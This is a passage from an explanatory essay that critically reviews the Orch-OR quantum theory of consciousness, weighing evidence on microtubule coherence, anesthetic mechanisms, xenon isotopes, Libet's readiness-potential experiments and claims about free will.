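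Orch-OR needs a superposition in which billions of tubulins are each arranged differently in the two alternatives. Even strong superradiance would not provide this. The molecules share one quantum of energy, and the alternatives differ only in which tryptophan has it, so at most two tryptophans differ between any two alternatives. Even if all 18 carbon and nitrogen nuclei in their rings shifted completely clear of their original positions, Hameroff and Penrose's formula would give an E_G of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ joules and a collapse after some 17,000 years.

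Superradiance also shortens the life of the shared state, because the energy leaves sooner. The brightest states that Babcock and colleagues calculated last only hundreds of femtoseconds. Collective optical effects also need not be distinctively quantum. If a fixed amount of energy is spread over N small radio antennas that oscillate in step, they radiate it N times as fast as one antenna would.

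It is also unclear where ultraviolet light inside the skull would come from. Cells emit extremely faint light when they process oxygen, and Babcock and colleagues suggest that tryptophan networks might use it for signalling, but they say the connection is far from clear. Kalra and colleagues think living things are unlikely to use tubulin to harvest light.

### Light that comes out late

Delayed luminescence is light that a material keeps emitting well after the light source is turned off. In April 2022 the physicist Jack Tuszyński, who has worked with Hameroff since the early microtubule models, presented an experiment on it at a conference. New Scientist reported that his team had shone blue light on tubulin and on microtubules. Tubulin took hundreds of milliseconds to emit half of the trapped light, and microtubules took more than a second. Anesthetics shortened the delay by about a fifth,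 but an anticonvulsant did not.

These times are longer than the 25 milliseconds that Orch-OR requires, but they measure how long energy stays trapped. Glow-in-the-dark paint stores energy for minutes without any lasting superposition, because its electrons get stuck in states they escape slowly. A classical account of the microtubule experiment would predict the same kind of delay, and a drug that altered the traps would change the delay.

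The dark states in Babcock and colleagues' calculation are a weak candidate for a quantum explanation, because a tryptophan in the same model loses its energy as heat in about 0.3 nanoseconds. The darkest state would take tens of seconds to emit a photon. Even a state that needed only ten seconds would emit one less than once in every 30 billion times it was excited.

### An MRI signal in step with the heart

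In 2022 Christian Kerskens and David López Pérez reported possible signs of entanglement in living human brains. They borrowed an argument from proposed tests of quantum gravity, which holds that if an unknown process can entangle two quantum systems, the process cannot itself be classical. They took the nuclear spins of hydrogen in the brain's water as the quantum systems and brain activity as the unknown process. Using an MRI sequence designed to suppress the ordinary signal, they found bursts of signal that occurred in step with the heartbeat and depended on whether the person was awake. They inferred that the bursts came from entangled spins and that brain functions related to consciousness had entangled them.

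The chemist Warren Warren, a pioneer of the type of MRI signal involved, disputed this interpretation in *Comment on: ‘Experimental indications of non-classical brain function’* (2023). The Debrief's *Scientists investigate quantum consciousness but the brain may still defy physics* reports that critics quickly proposed conventional explanations. Each heartbeat changes an MRI signal by moving blood and brain tissue, and circulation differs between waking and sleep. Magnetised water also produces its own weak magnetic field, which makes distant spins affect one another. The resulting signals can look as if they came from joint quantum states of two molecules, but classical equations for the water's magnetisation also predict them.

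Entanglement would be hard to produce in these conditions. In a typical 3-tesla scanner at body temperature, spins pointing along the magnetic field outnumber those pointing against it by only about 10 in a million. Radio pulses and the interaction between two spins are not enough to entangle them when their state is this close to random. For Kerskens and Pérez to be right, the unknown process would have to do something more, and a burst in the signal does not show that it did. Their experiment did not involve microtubules or measure how long any entanglement lasted.

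### The measured times compared

Echternach proposes testing microtubules with the kind of laser experiment that physicists use on photosynthetic proteins, and expects coherence to last between femtoseconds and picoseconds. Echternach's estimate, which assumes that water near tryptophan screens electric forces unusually well, is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ seconds. That is still 500 times too short for the version of Orch-OR with beats.

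Only the photosynthesis rows in the table below give coherence times. The microtubule times describe other things, so even the longest meets neither of the theory's requirements. The time for Kalra and colleagues comes from their diffusion coefficient, and the time for each electrical resonance is the length of one cycle.

| Experiment | Time | What lasts that long | Compared with 10⁻⁸ seconds | Compared with 25 milliseconds |
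|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photosynthesis, Chen and colleagues | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ s | Electronic coherence | 500,000 times shorter | 10¹² times shorter |
| Photosynthesis, Chen and colleagues | 3 × 10⁻¹³ s | Vibrations in step | 30,000 times shorter | 8 × 10¹⁰ times shorter |
| FMO at 277 kelvin, original claim | At least 3 × 10⁻¹³ s | Coherence, probably of vibrations | Up to 30,000 times shorter | Up to 8 × 10¹⁰ times shorter |
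| Energy migration, Kalra and colleagues | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ s | A random walk of 6.6 nanometres | 3 times shorter | 7 million times shorter |
| Electrical resonances, Sahu and colleagues | 5 × 10⁻⁹ to 8 × 10⁻⁸ s | One cycle of the oscillation | From half as long to 8 times as long | At least 300,000 times shorter |
| Superradiance, Babcock and colleagues | Not measured | – | – | – |
| Delayed luminescence in microtubules | More than 1 s | Storage of half the trapped light | Over 100 million times longer | Over 40 times longer |
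| MRI, Kerskens and Pérez | Not measured | – | – | – |

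## Do anesthetics act through microtubules?

Researchers can use anesthetics to test Orch-OR without measuring how long a superposition lasts. A moderate dose of an anesthetic gas removes consciousness while the heart keeps beating and much of the brain stays active. If the gas does this by acting on microtubules, Penrose and Hameroff are right at least that microtubules matter for consciousness. But microtubules could matter without quantum effects, so supporting the theory also requires evidence that anesthetics disturb a quantum state inside them.

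### Potency and olive oil

Around 1900, Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton independently found that the better an anesthetic dissolves in olive oil, the less of it is needed. If one gas dissolves ten times as well as another, about a tenth of the concentration has the same effect. This Meyer–Overton correlation holds over several orders of magnitude. It suggests that anesthetics act at an oily site, where weak London forces hold them rather than chemical bonds.

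*Anesthetic Alterations of Collective Terahertz Oscillations in Tubulin Correlate with Clinical Potency* (Craddock, Kurian and colleagues, 2017) lists evidence against the obvious candidate for where anesthetics act, the fatty membrane around each neuron. As the molecules in a series get longer, the anesthetic effect disappears at a certain length, even though solubility in oil keeps rising. Mirror-image forms of the same drug can also differ in potency. Both facts suggest that anesthetics act in pockets of a particular size and shape, which proteins have.

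Hameroff thinks anesthetics act by binding in pockets in tubulin, where they would disrupt the dipoles among the aromatic rings. Craddock and colleagues modelled eight anesthetics and found that the more potent ones disturbed tubulin's fast vibrations more. This is weak evidence that anesthetics act through tubulin, because similar forces determine how well a molecule dissolves in oil and how well it binds in any oily pocket. For example, in 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb found that many anesthetics inhibit luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow, at about the concentrations that anesthetise animals. Mammals don't have luciferase, so anesthetics can't work through it in mammals.

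The neuroscientist Michael Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, gives two further reasons to expect a single target. The first is that the effective dose of a gas varies little between species, although their ion channels differ. The second is that doses of different gases add up. Half a dose of isoflurane plus half a dose of cyclopropane has the effect of a full dose, although isoflurane acts strongly on receptors for the transmitter GABA and cyclopropane hardly affects them. Wiest cites a 2008 review by Edmond Eger and colleagues, which found that no ion channel or combination of channels could explain the pattern. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* (2025) likewise presents this as a finding about loss of consciousness.

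However, Eger's review was about immobility, which researchers measure by the concentration of gas that stops half of their subjects from moving in response to a painful stimulus. Immobility depends mainly on the spinal cord, so a puzzle about it may not extend to consciousness. Additive doses also don't require a single target, because the effects of drugs that act on different channels can add up if they all reduce activity in the same network.

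### Mice with altered receptors

Most researchers think anesthetics act on several proteins, many of them in the membranes of neurons. The best-studied is the GABA-A receptor, a channel that usually makes a neuron less likely to fire when GABA opens it. Many anesthetics strengthen this effect.

Geneticists can test such a target by altering it and checking whether the drug still works. In 2003 Rachel Jurd and colleagues changed a single amino acid in the GABA-A receptor in mice. The anesthetics etomidate and propofol no longer stopped these mice from moving in response to a painful stimulus, and kept them unconscious for a much shorter time. The gases enflurane and halothane worked almost as well as in normal mice. By contrast, in 2004 Catherine Heurteaux and colleagues found that mice lacking a potassium channel called TREK-1 resisted several anesthetic gases but responded normally to the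 barbiturate pentobarbital.

Etomidate is a difficult case for Orch-OR. Kalra and colleagues found that it shortens the distance energy travels in isolated microtubules. But in living mice, altering one membrane receptor removes much of the drug's effect, even though the mice's tubulin is unchanged. If etomidate's action on microtubules were enough to remove consciousness, these mice should have responded to the drug as ordinary mice do.

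Other anesthetics have different main targets. According to *Xenon Anesthesia and Nuclear Spin Effects in Chiral Systems* (Wang and Ozturk, 2026), the leading explanation for xenon is that it blocks the NMDA receptor, which normally excites neurons, and it also acts on potassium channels. Wiest accepts that GABA receptors contribute to isoflurane's effect, since mice whose GABA receptors don't work are somewhat resistant to the drug. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* (Kanaya, Kuwajima and colleagues, 2025) adds another target, a calcium channel inside the cell. How general anesthesia works is still not fully understood, but these results fit the common view that different drugs disrupt communication within the brain in different ways.

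### Experiments with microtubule drugs

The best evidence that an anesthetic can act through microtubules comes from tadpoles. Wiest cites a 2013 study in which Emerson and colleagues used 1-aminoanthracene, a fluorescent anesthetic not used on patients. They made a version that bonds permanently to nearby proteins under near-ultraviolet light. When they shone the light on the tadpoles' forebrains, the animals stayed immobile for longer than usual, and the protein it had bonded to was tubulin, which microtubules are made of. In a test tube, the drug hindered the assembly of microtubules. After an hour in a solution of epothilone D or discodermolide, which stabilise microtubules, tadpoles needed significantly more 1-aminoanthracene to stop them moving.

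These findings support one another, but they concern an unusual anesthetic, and the experiments measured movement, not consciousness. The mechanism they suggest is also classical, because a drug can hinder microtubule assembly without affecting any quantum superposition.

In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) timed how long eight male rats in Wiest's laboratory took to lose their righting reflex under 4 per cent isoflurane, a common anesthetic. This reflex makes a rat roll back onto its feet when turned over, and losing it is the standard sign of unconsciousness in rodents. Each rat had three to six sessions before an injection of epothilone B, a microtubule-stabilising drug that reaches the brain, and eight to eleven sessions after it. After the injection, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer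 to lose the reflex (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 109 seconds), and seven of the eight took longer. The effect was large (Cohen's d, the difference divided by the typical spread, was 1.9). The people who timed the rats did not know which injections contained the drug.

The main weakness is that every session with the drug came after every session without it, and no control group received only dummy injections on the same schedule. Rats can become tolerant to isoflurane, which would also slow them down. From control sessions two days apart, Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance adds 2.5 seconds a day, or 40 seconds over 16 days, and concluded that this was too little to explain the result. But the confidence interval runs from −10.5 to 14.5 seconds a day, so over 16 days tolerance could have made the rats anywhere from 168 seconds faster to 232 seconds slower.

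Without eight outlying sessions, the interval for the delay shrinks to 13 to 43 seconds, which includes the 40 seconds the researchers attributed to tolerance. Four other rats that never received epothilone also slowed by 69 seconds over about 70 days of sessions. After a 41-day break, these rats slowed by 4.5 seconds a day, the same rate as the treated rats after their injection. Epothilone may have had an effect, but this design can't separate that effect from tolerance.

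In *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice* (2025), Li, You and colleagues gave parallel groups of 11 or 12 male mice a drug or saline for two to five weeks. They then raised the isoflurane by 0.1 per cent every 15 minutes and recorded when each mouse lost its righting reflex. Epothilone D, a close relative of the drug in the rat study, had the opposite effect, lowering the concentration at which half the mice lost the reflex from 0.97 to 0.75 per cent. Vinblastine, which breaks microtubules down, lowered it by about as much, while paclitaxel, another stabiliser, raised it slightly. Morphine, whose main targets are opioid receptors, raised it more than paclitaxel did.

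| Drug | Effect on microtubules | Subjects | Response to anesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epothilone D or discodermolide | Stabilises | Tadpoles | Needed more 1-aminoanthracene |
| Epothilone B | Stabilises | 8 rats | Took 69 seconds longer under isoflurane |
| Epothilone D | Stabilises | 12 mice | Needed 23% less isoflurane |
| Paclitaxel | Stabilises | 11 mice | Needed 7% more isoflurane |
| Vinblastine | Breaks down | 11 mice | Needed 24% less isoflurane |
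| Taxanes (such as paclitaxel) | Stabilise | Breast-cancer patients | Needed more opioid, but no significant change in anesthetic |

The mouse study has flaws too. The control mice received saline without the solvents used in some of the drugs, and epothilone D changed the blood's acidity and carbon dioxide level. Paclitaxel and vinblastine also reach the brain poorly.

Some summaries leave out the conflict between the two experiments. Wiest and Puniani (2025), in *Conscious active inference II*, write that the mouse study "dramatically confirmed" that microtubule drugs interact with isoflurane. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, say that it broadly replicated the rat study. The mouse study does support the general claim that these drugs change an animal's sensitivity to anesthesia. But Ma and Wang themselves say Orch-OR predicts that stabilising microtubules should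 delay or weaken anesthesia, and epothilone D had the opposite effect. The experiments used different species, doses and versions of epothilone, so neither result refutes the other.

The evidence from patients is limited. In 2015 Linganna and colleagues reviewed the records of women who had surgery for breast cancer. Those who had already received taxanes had a larger rise in blood pressure at incision and needed more opioids. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that these patients' heart rates and anesthetic doses did not differ significantly from those of other patients. Taxanes often damage nerves outside the brain and cause pain, which could explain the greater need for opioids. Ma and Wang cite no later study of patients and call for larger, preregistered experiments in independent laboratories.

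### The colchicine objection

In 1995 the philosophers Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland pointed out that people with gout take colchicine, a drug that breaks down microtubules, and stay conscious. Penrose and Hameroff replied that little colchicine gets into the brain, and that microtubules in neurons are more stable than those in dividing cells. Hameroff has also cited experiments in which colchicine disrupted microtubules in the brains of rats and impaired their learning.

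This answers the gout example well. But a rat that learns badly is still awake, and many kinds of brain damage impair learning. The tadpole study makes the question more pressing, because 1-aminoanthracene binds to tubulin near the colchicine site and hinders assembly in a similar way. If this effect were enough to anesthetise an animal, colchicine should also anesthetise it once enough of the drug reached the right parts of the brain.

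### Xenon and nuclear spin

The experiment that seems to point most directly to quantum physics used xenon. Xenon isotopes have the same electrons and so almost the same chemistry, but only some have a nuclear spin. In *Nuclear Spin Attenuates the Anesthetic Potency of Xenon Isotopes in Mice*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2018) divided 80 male mice into four groups and gave each group a different isotope, adding 0.5 per cent isoflurane because xenon is a weak anesthetic.

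The two xenon isotopes without spin made half the mice lose their righting reflex at concentrations of 15 and 16 per cent, while the two with spin required 22 and 23 per cent. Li, Lu and colleagues suggested that xenon with spin takes part in conscious processing and so partly counteracts its own anesthetic effect.

They also calculated how much xenon the mice would have needed without isoflurane, and got 70 and 72 per cent for the isotopes without spin and 99 and 105 per cent for those with it. A dose of 105 per cent would require more than normal atmospheric pressure. The calculation assumes that the effects of the two gases add up, and isoflurane supplied nearly four-fifths of the dose. Wang and Ozturk point out that both gases compete for the same site on the NMDA receptor, so xenon might weaken isoflurane's effect. That would distort the calculated doses, but would not by itself explain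 why isotopes with spin are weaker.

The xenon result still needs independent replication. *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience* (Neven, Zalcman and colleagues, 2024) treats it as unconfirmed. In May 2026 Wang and Ozturk cited no replication and wrote that any interpretation still depends on whether the result is reproducible. A related experiment with calcium found no effect of nuclear spin. According to Ma and Wang, Chen and colleagues deepened anesthesia in mice in 2020 by lowering the calcium in their brains, then reversed the effect equally well with either calcium-43, which has a nuclear spin, or calcium-40, which does not. This counts against Fisher's theory of nuclear spins more directly than against the xenon result.

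If the xenon effect is real, it may not involve microtubules. Smith, Zadeh Haghighi and colleagues (2021), in *Radical pairs may play a role in xenon-induced general anesthesia*, attribute it to pairs of electrons whose spins influence a chemical reaction. The magnetism of a xenon nucleus with spin would change how much of each product forms. Wang and Ozturk object that nobody has found such pairs at the sites where anesthetics bind.

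They propose instead that spin affects how easily xenon passes through chiral molecules, which differ from their mirror images as a left hand does from a right. Less of the xenon with spin would then reach its target. Their model reproduces the difference in potency between isotopes, but only because they chose a strong enough interaction. The difference vanishes if the energies of the two spin directions are less than about 0.02 electronvolts apart. Neither explanation requires large-scale entanglement.

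### From microtubules to a quantum state

Wiest argues that the evidence from anesthesia favours a quantum theory over a classical one. The most natural classical explanation is that disrupting microtubules slows the transport of supplies to synapses and so weakens signals between neurons. Isoflurane does weaken these signals, but experiments have traced this effect to mitochondria and to syntaxin 1A, a protein that helps release transmitter, so Wiest considers the classical explanation unsupported. He proposes that anesthetics bind to many proteins but selectively remove consciousness because even weak binding can disrupt a delicate entangled state, while processes that were never coherent continue.

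His argument about synapses also weakens the case for microtubules, because if other proteins account for isoflurane's effect on synapses, less remains for microtubules to explain. There are also possible classical explanations besides transport. Craddock, St George and colleagues, including Hameroff, note in *Computational Predictions of Volatile Anesthetic Interactions with the Microtubule Cytoskeleton* (2012) that GABA-A receptors attach to microtubules through other proteins and need intact microtubules to work. Microtubules also affect the flow of sodium and calcium into neurons. Epothilone could therefore change an animal's response to isoflurane by changing how its receptors and channels behave. This might also explain why epothilone D protected the tadpoles against allopregnanolone, a steroid anesthetic that acts on GABA-A receptors.

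A change in sensitivity to anesthetics does not identify their target, let alone the physical basis of consciousness. *Microglia facilitate and stabilize the response to general anesthesia* reports that mice without microglia, the brain's immune cells, take longer to lose consciousness and wake up sooner. In *Parafacial GABAergic neurone ablation induces behavioural resistance to volatile anaesthetic-induced hypnosis* (2025), mice became resistant after researchers destroyed a small group of neurons in the brainstem. Anesthetics can affect microtubules as a side effect. *Transient changes in white matter microstructure during general anesthesia* describes how sevoflurane adds phosphate groups to tau, a protein that helps stabilize microtubules. In one experiment on mice, the extra phosphate groups were present an hour after anesthesia and gone a day later.

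Wiest also points out that anesthetic gases stop the movements of plants and single-celled organisms, which have microtubules but no neurons. He takes this to mean that human consciousness developed from a more primitive process in all cells. But these organisms show no other sign of consciousness, so immobility is poor evidence that a gas has removed consciousness. *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* (2026) reports a related objection by Bernard Baars and David Edelman, that microtubules are also common in brain regions not associated with conscious experience.

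The evidence for microtubules and the evidence for quantum effects come from separate experiments. The drug studies measured no quantum property, and the xenon study did not test microtubules. To connect them, Ma and Wang suggest measuring energy transfer in microtubules with many anesthetics at several doses, and checking whether the more potent drugs reduce it more. This pattern has so far appeared only in computer models. Experimenters could also include oily compounds that do not anesthetise. But even a close match with potency would not prove that microtubules are the cause, as luciferase shows.

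A stronger test would be to breed mice with tubulin that anesthetics cannot bind, following the experiments on GABA-A receptors. This would be difficult, because in simulations Kalra and colleagues found 16 places on tubulin where etomidate and isoflurane might attach, and changing many of them could damage the microtubules. If such mice were healthy and resisted anesthesia, that would confirm tubulin as a target. To link this result to Orch-OR, researchers would still have to detect a superposition in normal microtubules and show that anesthetics remove consciousness by destroying that superposition.

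## If Orch-OR were true, would it explain conscious choice?

Suppose Penrose and Hameroff are right about the physics. When Alice decides whether to lie, the superposition in her microtubules contains a "truth" pattern and a "lie" pattern, and the one that survives the collapse determines what she says. Whether she chose freely still depends on why that pattern survived instead of the other.

### A law that nobody has written

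*How quantum brain biology can rescue conscious free will* (Hameroff, 2012) describes two influences on the outcome of a collapse. One is the computation before the collapse, which follows the Schrödinger equation and could be reproduced by an algorithm. The other comes from "non-computable values" in the structure of spacetime and acts at the moment of collapse. Hameroff concludes that conscious choices are "neither random nor algorithmically deterministic". *Consciousness, Microtubules, & ‘Orch OR’* (Hameroff, 2014) calls these values "Platonic", a word usually applied to truths that hold whether or not anyone knows them.

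Hameroff and Penrose are more cautious in their joint account. They write that collapse "could" select states by some new, non-computational physics, but they offer no law linking brain states to outcomes. Under their existing rule, the moment of each collapse is random. The superposition keeps changing until then, so a late collapse might leave Alice with a different pattern from an early one. Even if a strict law governed the selection, her decision would still depend partly on luck, unless the new physics also fixed the timing.

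In the beat-frequency version of Orch-OR, collapse sets the timing of an oscillation between two alternatives but does not select either one. Hameroff and Penrose do not explain how that would settle a choice between telling the truth and lying.

### Determined without an algorithm

A process can be non-computable and still be determined, so a choice that is "neither random nor algorithmic" need not be a third possibility besides chance and determinism. For example, whether a given program ever stops is a fixed fact, although no algorithm can work it out for every program. Suppose Alice's decisions are numbered, and a law of collapse makes her tell the truth on decision *n* if program *n* stops and lie if it doesn't. No computer could predict everything she would do over an endless series of decisions, yet in 1,000 replays of decision 12, she would do the same thing every time. Van Inwagen's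 consequence argument applies to such a law as it does to Newton's, because none of the argument's steps requires the laws of physics to be computable.

Non-computability is also a property of an infinite series of decisions, not of any single decision in it. A program could print the right answer for the twelfth decision, for example, so non-computability can't be what makes that choice free.

*The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* overlooks this distinction. It argues that an automaton whose behaviour came only from computation would be fully determined by its programming and would lack autonomy, so real free will needs a non-computational process. But if being determined deprives the automaton of autonomy, a non-computable law that determined its behaviour would do the same.

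If instead nothing fixes the outcome, the luck objection returns. Hameroff also describes the influence from spacetime as a "bias", which suggests a mixture of law and chance. The new law might, for example, raise the probability of telling the truth from 0.5 to 0.7. That would reduce the luck without removing it, and the probabilities would no longer follow the Born rule.

A defender could do better by giving up the demand for indeterminacy. Penrose's main interest is understanding, and a mathematician who sees that a proof is valid is no less free because the facts allowed no other conclusion. Alice might likewise be free because the collapse lets her grasp that she ought to tell the truth. This view of freedom is reasonable, but it is compatibilist, since it makes her freedom depend on how well she responds to reasons. The defender would also have to explain how values in the geometry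 of spacetime bear on whether to lie to a friend. Alice's memories and character affect her choice through the computation before the collapse, but Hameroff still needs to explain why the influence that spacetime adds at the collapse counts as hers.

### The missing factor in the firing threshold

Hameroff and Penrose also need a point at which collapse could affect neurons. For evidence of one, they cite *Unique features of action potential initiation in cortical neurons* (Naundorf, Wolf and Volgushev, 2006), which analysed recordings from 47 neurons in the visual cortex of cats. The voltage at which a spike began varied by up to 10 millivolts within a single recording, but by less than 2 millivolts in a simulation based on the standard Hodgkin-Huxley model. Hameroff and Penrose infer that an unknown "x-factor" helps determine whether a neuron fires, and suggest that it may be related to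 consciousness.

They mistakenly describe the cats as awake. According to the paper's supplement, Naundorf and colleagues kept the cats under halothane and nitrous oxide throughout the experiment and paralyzed them with another drug. If the varying threshold were a sign of conscious influence, it should have disappeared under anesthetics, which Hameroff believes remove consciousness by acting on microtubules.

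Hameroff and Penrose also contrast these neurons with neurons in slices of brain tissue. Naundorf and colleagues did not measure the variation in slices, because they mostly gave those neurons a constant current, but they cite an experiment by Gonzalo de Polavieja and colleagues, who gave isolated neurons a fluctuating input and found variation indistinguishable from that in living animals. The variation therefore does not require consciousness or even a whole brain.

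Naundorf and colleagues attribute their results to sodium channels, the pores that start a spike. In their model, each channel that opens makes its neighbours more likely to open, so the spike begins very abruptly. The model also has channels become temporarily unavailable and recover slowly, which makes the threshold vary. When the team blocked some of the channels with tetrodotoxin, spikes began less abruptly, as the model predicted. This result supports the model's explanation of the abrupt start more than its explanation of the varying threshold.

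In 2007 David McCormick and colleagues argued that the standard model can explain both features without cooperation between channels. A spike begins in the axon, some distance from the cell body, where the electrode usually sits. Current from the axon then reaches the cell body and makes the spike look more abrupt there, and its threshold more variable, than at its source. Simultaneous recordings from both places have since shown considerably less variation where the spike begins. Naundorf and Wolf (2007) replied in *Hodgkin and Huxley model* that this explanation assumes standard behaviour in the sodium channels, contrary to direct evidence. Both sides explain the spikes through channels and currents, without an x-factor.

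Hameroff and Penrose argued that the missing factor must alter the threshold without altering the voltage across the membrane. This seemed to rule out ordinary electrical influences, so they looked inside the neuron. However, *Impact of Fast Sodium Channel Inactivation on Spike Threshold Dynamics* points out that the temporary inactivation of sodium channels has exactly this effect. It also notes that the threshold depends on the neuron's average voltage, how quickly the voltage has been rising and the time since the last spike. Microtubules might still influence the threshold, but the fact that it varies is not evidence that they do.

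### Does consciousness come too late?

A conscious event could not make a choice that the brain had already made. The best-known evidence that conscious events come too late is from experiments by the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet. In the 1970s he studied patients who stayed awake during brain surgery. A stimulus to the hand produced a brief electrical response in the cortex after about 30 milliseconds, and patients reported feeling the stimulus almost immediately. When Libet stimulated the same area of cortex directly, it took up to 500 milliseconds of activity before they felt something in the hand. A short stimulus to the thalamus, a relay between the skin and the cortex, produced the early response but no feeling. Libet concluded that a sensation needs several hundred milliseconds of brain activity, and that the experience is then "referred" back to the time of the early response.

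*Consciousness, Cognition and the Neuronal Cytoskeleton* takes this to mean that the brain somehow "knows" at 30 milliseconds whether the activity will continue. But the patients gave their reports after the activity had continued, and by then their brains could date the sensation to the early response. *Postdiction* describes an example of Libet's in which a driver brakes for a boy who runs into the road. The driver's foot probably moves before the driver is aware of the boy, yet the driver reports seeing him first. This kind of referral can put events in a sensible order without anything traveling into the past.

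Libet's other well-known experiment concerned action. Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke had found that a build-up of electrical activity over the brain's movement areas, called the readiness potential, begins about 800 milliseconds before a person spontaneously moves a finger. Libet asked people to watch a dot moving round a clock face and note where it was when they became aware of deciding to move. On average they placed the decision about 200 milliseconds before the movement, several hundred milliseconds after the build-up began. Many researchers concluded that the decision was made in the brain before the person was aware of it. Libet thought that consciousness might still veto the movement, but *The collapse of the wave function as the mediator of free will* cites later studies that found a readiness potential before vetoes too.

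### Sending a decision into the past

Hameroff accepts that the build-up is a necessary preparation for the movement but denies that it is an unconscious decision. In his proposal, the conscious intention comes 200 milliseconds before the movement, and the accompanying collapse sends quantum information back in time to start the build-up. He bases this on Penrose's idea about entangled particles. When someone measures one of two entangled particles, the result matches the other's at once, however far apart they are. Penrose suggests that the influence travels back to when the particles were together and then forward to the second one.

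Entanglement can't carry a message. If two observers share many entangled pairs, each sees random results, and nothing one observer does changes the other's statistics. The correlation appears only when they compare results. This holds even if one measurement comes after the other, so a later intention could not alter average brain activity at an earlier time. The readiness potential is a change in average activity, so if a later intention could start it, an experimenter watching the electrodes could learn of decisions before anyone had made them.

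Hameroff and Penrose accept that quantum effects cannot by themselves send ordinary information into the past, but argue that they can achieve more when combined with ordinary signals. Their example is quantum teleportation, which transfers an unknown quantum state from one particle to another. But in teleportation, measurements on the receiver's particle give random results until an ordinary message arrives. In the brain, this message would have to leave after the intention and arrive before it, which no ordinary signal can do.

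The times do not fit either. Hameroff and Penrose say that the blurring of time should last roughly as long as a collapse takes. For a 25-millisecond collapse, the blurring would be far shorter than the 600 milliseconds between the start of the build-up and the reported decision. In the version with beats, it would be 60 million times too short. Hameroff and Penrose mention 500-millisecond collapses, which would come close, but conscious moments would then occur about twice a second instead of 40 times.

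To avoid paradoxes, Hameroff suggests that effects backward in time might change only past events whose consequences nobody has yet consciously observed. This fits poorly with Orch-OR, in which collapse needs no observer. A readiness potential involves ions moving in and around vast numbers of neurons, so under the theory's collapse rule, a superposition of its presence and absence should collapse long before anyone looks at the recording.

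Hameroff cites other evidence for effects that run backward in time in people. Dick Bierman and Dean Radin reported that the skin's electrical response to violent or sexual images began half a second to two seconds before the images appeared. Daryl Bem reported that, in eight studies, future events influenced people's choices, though Hameroff acknowledges that later attempts to repeat them had mixed results. He also cites physics experiments in which a later choice of measurement seems to determine whether two earlier particles were entangled. The earlier results look the same whatever the later choice, and the correlations emerge only when researchers sort the earlier results by the later ones. Anton Zeilinger, the senior physicist on one of the experiments, said that quantum mechanics can "mimic" an influence of the future on the past.

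### A build-up made of noise

The problem that Hameroff set out to solve has a simpler answer. In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed that the readiness potential is mostly an effect of averaging. In their model, a weak urge to move pushes brain activity towards a threshold, while a leak keeps pulling it back. The activity fluctuates randomly just below the threshold, and the person moves when it crosses.

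Researchers can see the readiness potential clearly only if they line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average them. Each recording then ends with a fluctuation that reached the threshold, so the average rises smoothly even if no decision began the rise. Similarly, if someone lined up the weeks before each moment a wandering share price first reached 100 dollars and averaged them, the average would climb towards 100 dollars without anyone having planned it.

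Schurger and colleagues tested the model by interrupting people with an unpredictable sound and asking them to move at once. If activity is sometimes close to the threshold by chance, people should react fastest at those times. The fastest reactions did follow a slow build-up that had begun well before the sound, even though people had not been preparing to move at that moment.

If this account is right, the start of the build-up is not an unconscious decision, and the conscious decision does not need to cause it backward in time. In this account, noise helps determine when people move, but the noise need not be quantum. The account also concerns a task that gave people no reason to move at one moment rather than another, whereas Alice has reasons both to lie and to tell the truth.

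Hameroff and Penrose themselves claim only that backward-in-time effects could provide "a semblance of free will". Even if an intention did start the readiness potential, we would still have to explain why Alice formed that intention and not the opposite one.

### Why should collapse feel like anything?

Orch-OR is also supposed to explain why choices come with experience. Hameroff and Penrose treat the "proto-conscious" element in every collapse as a basic feature of spacetime, perhaps as important to physics as mass, spin or charge, and say that experience does not arise from anything simpler. They hold that a collapse in an unorganised system has no information or meaning. Their view resembles the philosophy of Alfred North Whitehead, who held that the world consists of "occasions of experience".

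Orch-OR includes a connection between collapse and feeling but does not explain it. Every theory has to take something as basic, and physicists accept charge without explaining it because it affects how electrons move. Proto-consciousness has no such effect in Orch-OR as it stands. The formula for the collapse time contains masses and distances, and it would give the same answer if collapses involved no feeling.

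Orch-OR has one advantage over other views that put experience into the basic constituents of matter. Those views have to explain how countless tiny experiences combine into one person's. In Orch-OR, all the participating tubulins belong to a single quantum state that collapses in a single event, which gives a physical reason to expect one experience. But no rule explains why a given pattern of tubulins should feel like seeing a vase, or like making up one's mind.

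The link between E_G and the intensity of experience creates another difficulty. By Hameroff and Penrose's estimate, a 10-kilogram cat in a superposition of alive and dead would collapse in less than 10⁻⁴³ seconds, so its E_G would be more than 10⁴¹ times that of a 25-millisecond conscious moment. A heavy laboratory pointer could also far exceed a brain's E_G, yet nobody supposes that it has an overwhelming experience. Hameroff and Penrose would answer that the pointer's collapse is not orchestrated, because it processes no information and has no memory. But then conscious collapses differ from others mainly in how the system is organised, and conventional theories of consciousness also appeal to how a brain is organised.

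Hameroff and Penrose could reply that a conscious choice *is* an organised collapse, so the experience has whatever effects the collapse has. Consciousness would then be more than a by-product of the brain. But a neuroscientist who thinks that a conscious choice is a pattern of firing neurons can make the same argument without invoking gravity or a new law of physics.
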